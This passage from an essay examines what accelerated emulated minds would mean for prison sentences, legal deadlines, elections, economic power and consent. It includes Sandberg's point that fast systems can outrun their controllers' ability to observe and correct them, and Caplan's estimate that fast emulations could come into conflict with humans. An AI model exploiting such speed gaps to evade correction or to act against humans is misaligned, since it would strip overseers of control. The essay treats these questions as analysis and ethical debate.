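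Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013) raised the more general worry that states soon apply methods designed for the worst offenders to anyone without enough power or money to avoid them. Speed would make this easier. Each year in prison costs a great deal, which gives governments some reason to keep sentences short. That reason would disappear if a thousand-year sentence cost no more than a day's computing.

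Accelerated punishment also separates two things that ordinary prison does together, punishing the offender and protecting the public. If subjective time is what counts, the sentence can still make the offender suffer in proportion to the crime, but it protects the public for less than nine hours. A court could instead run an emulated offender for four subjective years, which takes 35 hours at k = 1,000, and keep them paused for the rest of four outside years. This would protect the public for four years without adding to the punishment, although the prisoner would return to children who were four years older.

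Mistakes would be much harder to correct. A person convicted in an English crown court has 28 days to apply for permission to appeal. A prisoner running at a million times human speed would finish the 1,000-year sentence on the first day, so new evidence that cleared them a week later would come too late to shorten it. After a thousand years, the prisoner might also have little in common with the person who was convicted, and might not even remember the crime. Sandberg suggests that people and organisations have a "change budget", meaning they can absorb only so much change before they lose what made them who they were. He thinks the amount of change uses up this budget, not the span of time.

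The same technology could make punishment milder. A parent serving a subjective year at k = 1,000 would be away from their children for less than nine hours of real time. That would be kinder to the children, but the parent would still experience a year without seeing them, unless the prison slowed the parent down for visits.

### Votes, contracts and deadlines

Most laws that mention time assume that everyone experiences it at the same rate. If fast and slow minds shared a legal system, each of these laws would have to specify whether it meant time on an ordinary clock or time as the mind experiences it.

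| Rule | Set by the outside clock, it lasts this long for a mind at k = 1,000 | Set by that mind's clock, it lasts this long outside |
|---|---|---|
| An eight-hour working day | 333 days | 29 seconds |
| Fourteen days to cancel a purchase | 38 years | 20 minutes |
| Twenty-eight days to appeal | 77 years | 40 minutes |
| A four-year term of government | 4,000 years | 35 hours |

Working hours clearly ought to follow the worker's clock, and a deadline to cancel a purchase could follow the buyer's. A fair clock is harder to find when both sides need time. In a one-hour negotiation, a side running 1,000 times faster has 42 days to study the clauses. The slow side could ask for more time, but the fast side would then have to pause or wait through years of its own life.

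Elections are harder still if fast and slow voters choose one government. With a vote every four outside years, the fast voters could live and die without ever voting. Holding elections every 35 hours, which is four years to the fast voters, would leave humans no time to follow the issues. Fast minds could govern their own affairs and leave shared matters, such as power supplies and land, to a slower government, but their local rules could change thousands of times before that government reviewed them.

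Copying could swamp elections with new voters, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest that somebody who makes copies might have to share their vote with the copies. Speeding up creates no new voters, but Bostrom's rule about desires causes a problem if we use it to decide how much a person's wishes should count. At k = 1,000, an emulation that has wanted to be king for one calendar year has wanted it for a thousand subjective years. By his rule, its desire outweighs the opposite desires of 999 otherwise similar people who held theirs for the same calendar year at k = 1. Bostrom thought it absurd that someone could gain a claim to the throne by sleeping, but gaining one by buying a faster computer seems hardly better. He does say duration is at best one factor among several, and one person, one vote is a good way to keep duration out of elections.

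Sandberg describes how differences in speed create differences in power. Where the fastest competitor takes most of the reward, being fast matters more than being good, and anyone who can't afford the newest system falls further behind. He cites an estimate that a one-millisecond advantage in financial trading was worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The slowest participant also sets the pace of any conversation, so fast systems have a reason to deal mainly with each other.

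He also describes two gaps between fast systems and human judgment. A cybernetic gap opens when a system changes faster than its controllers can observe and correct it, and an ethical gap opens when it acts faster than people can decide what it should do. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, barely enough time for a phone call, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. An adviser running at k = 1,000 could do three and a half days of thinking in those five minutes, but the humans would still have only five minutes to decide whether to trust its advice.

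Running fast can be a financial disadvantage. A million dollars invested at 5% a year earns $50,000 per calendar year, but only $50 per subjective year for a mind at k = 1,000. Most fast minds would therefore have to work for a living, while humans and slow emulations could live on their investments.

### A society divided by speed

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a society much like this. Emulations do nearly all the work, and most of them earn just enough to keep running. Faster ones tend to have higher status, and managers typically run faster than those they manage. Emulations that retire slow down to save money. Humans no longer earn wages, but they own much of the wealth.

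The economist Bryan Caplan admires the book but, writing on Econlib in 2016, doubts that such a society would be safe for humans. In Hanson's scenario, emulations live through years in a single outside day, so even a small risk of conflict in each of their generations adds up to a very high risk in each human generation. If the risk per emulation generation is q and n of these generations pass, the chance of at least one conflict is

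1 − (1 − q)^n

At k = 1,000, a thousand emulation generations pass in one human generation. If q is 0.1%, the chance of conflict in that time is 63%, and if q is 1%, conflict is practically certain. Caplan also expects q to rise, because within a few generations the emulations would have a separate identity and few ties to humans. They would also greatly outnumber rich people who no longer contributed anything to the economy.

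The formula assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others and depends on how much time the emulations live through. This is plausible for resentment and cultural change, but less so for conflicts started by outside events, such as electricity shortages, because running the emulations faster doesn't make those events more frequent.

Caplan thinks emulations would endanger humans only if they had human-like psychology. He expects employers to choose robot-like people to emulate, in which case humans would stay in charge. He also doubts that emulations would be conscious, but says that if they were, their lives would be hard, "if not hellish". Selecting obedient workers might reduce the danger to humans, but it would not improve the workers' lives, and they would be less likely to complain.

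### Poor surroundings and consent

An operator could give an emulation a bare room to save money. If the mind itself takes a great deal of computing, a convincing world adds almost nothing to the cost, so this would be like refusing a prisoner a window to save a few pence. If the mind takes much less, the operator has a real reason to economise. Poor surroundings don't necessarily wrong anyone, since many people would accept a plain office for good pay if they could go home afterwards.

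Speed makes it harder to excuse bad conditions as temporary. An operator who promises a better world in three months makes an emulation at k = 1,000 wait about 250 years. The operator might reply that the emulation is still better off than if nobody had created it. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma's makers arguing this, and answer that a life can be worth living on balance and still include serious wrongs. Parents who neglect a child can't defend themselves by saying the child wouldn't exist without them.

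It would be better if the emulation had agreed to its speed and surroundings, but valid consent is hard to get. The person whose brain was scanned could agree beforehand, and the emulation would remember agreeing. But someone who signs up for a month at k = 1,000 commits a later self to 83 subjective years. That self may change its mind long before the month ends, so the operators should keep asking. Asking once every subjective month means asking every 44 minutes of real time, which software would have to do. A simpler safeguard is to let the mind slow or pause itself whenever it likes.

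In joint speedup the inhabitant can't measure k from inside, so it can't tell whether the operators are keeping to the agreed speed. It would need a trustworthy signal from an outside clock, but operators who control everything it perceives could fake the signal. Emma's makers find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just come back from a nice vacation. If she agreed to work while believing this, her agreement would be based on a lie.

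Operators could also design a mind that likes being fast and doesn't mind a bare room. Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar plan, in which humans create digital minds that willingly protect human privileges. They suggest asking how we would judge treating human children the same way. We accept that parents teach children their values, but many people would object to parents who engineered a child's genes to produce particular attitudes. Bradley and Saad likewise reject consent that a company has produced by deception and brainwashing.

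People who share a simulated world must all run at the same speed, so one person's choice affects everyone else's. Suppose that 90 of a town's 100 inhabitants vote to speed up from k = 10 to k = 1,000. The other ten can speed up too and see much less of their families outside, or stay at k = 10 and lose their neighbours, who will live for a century in the next 37 days of real time.
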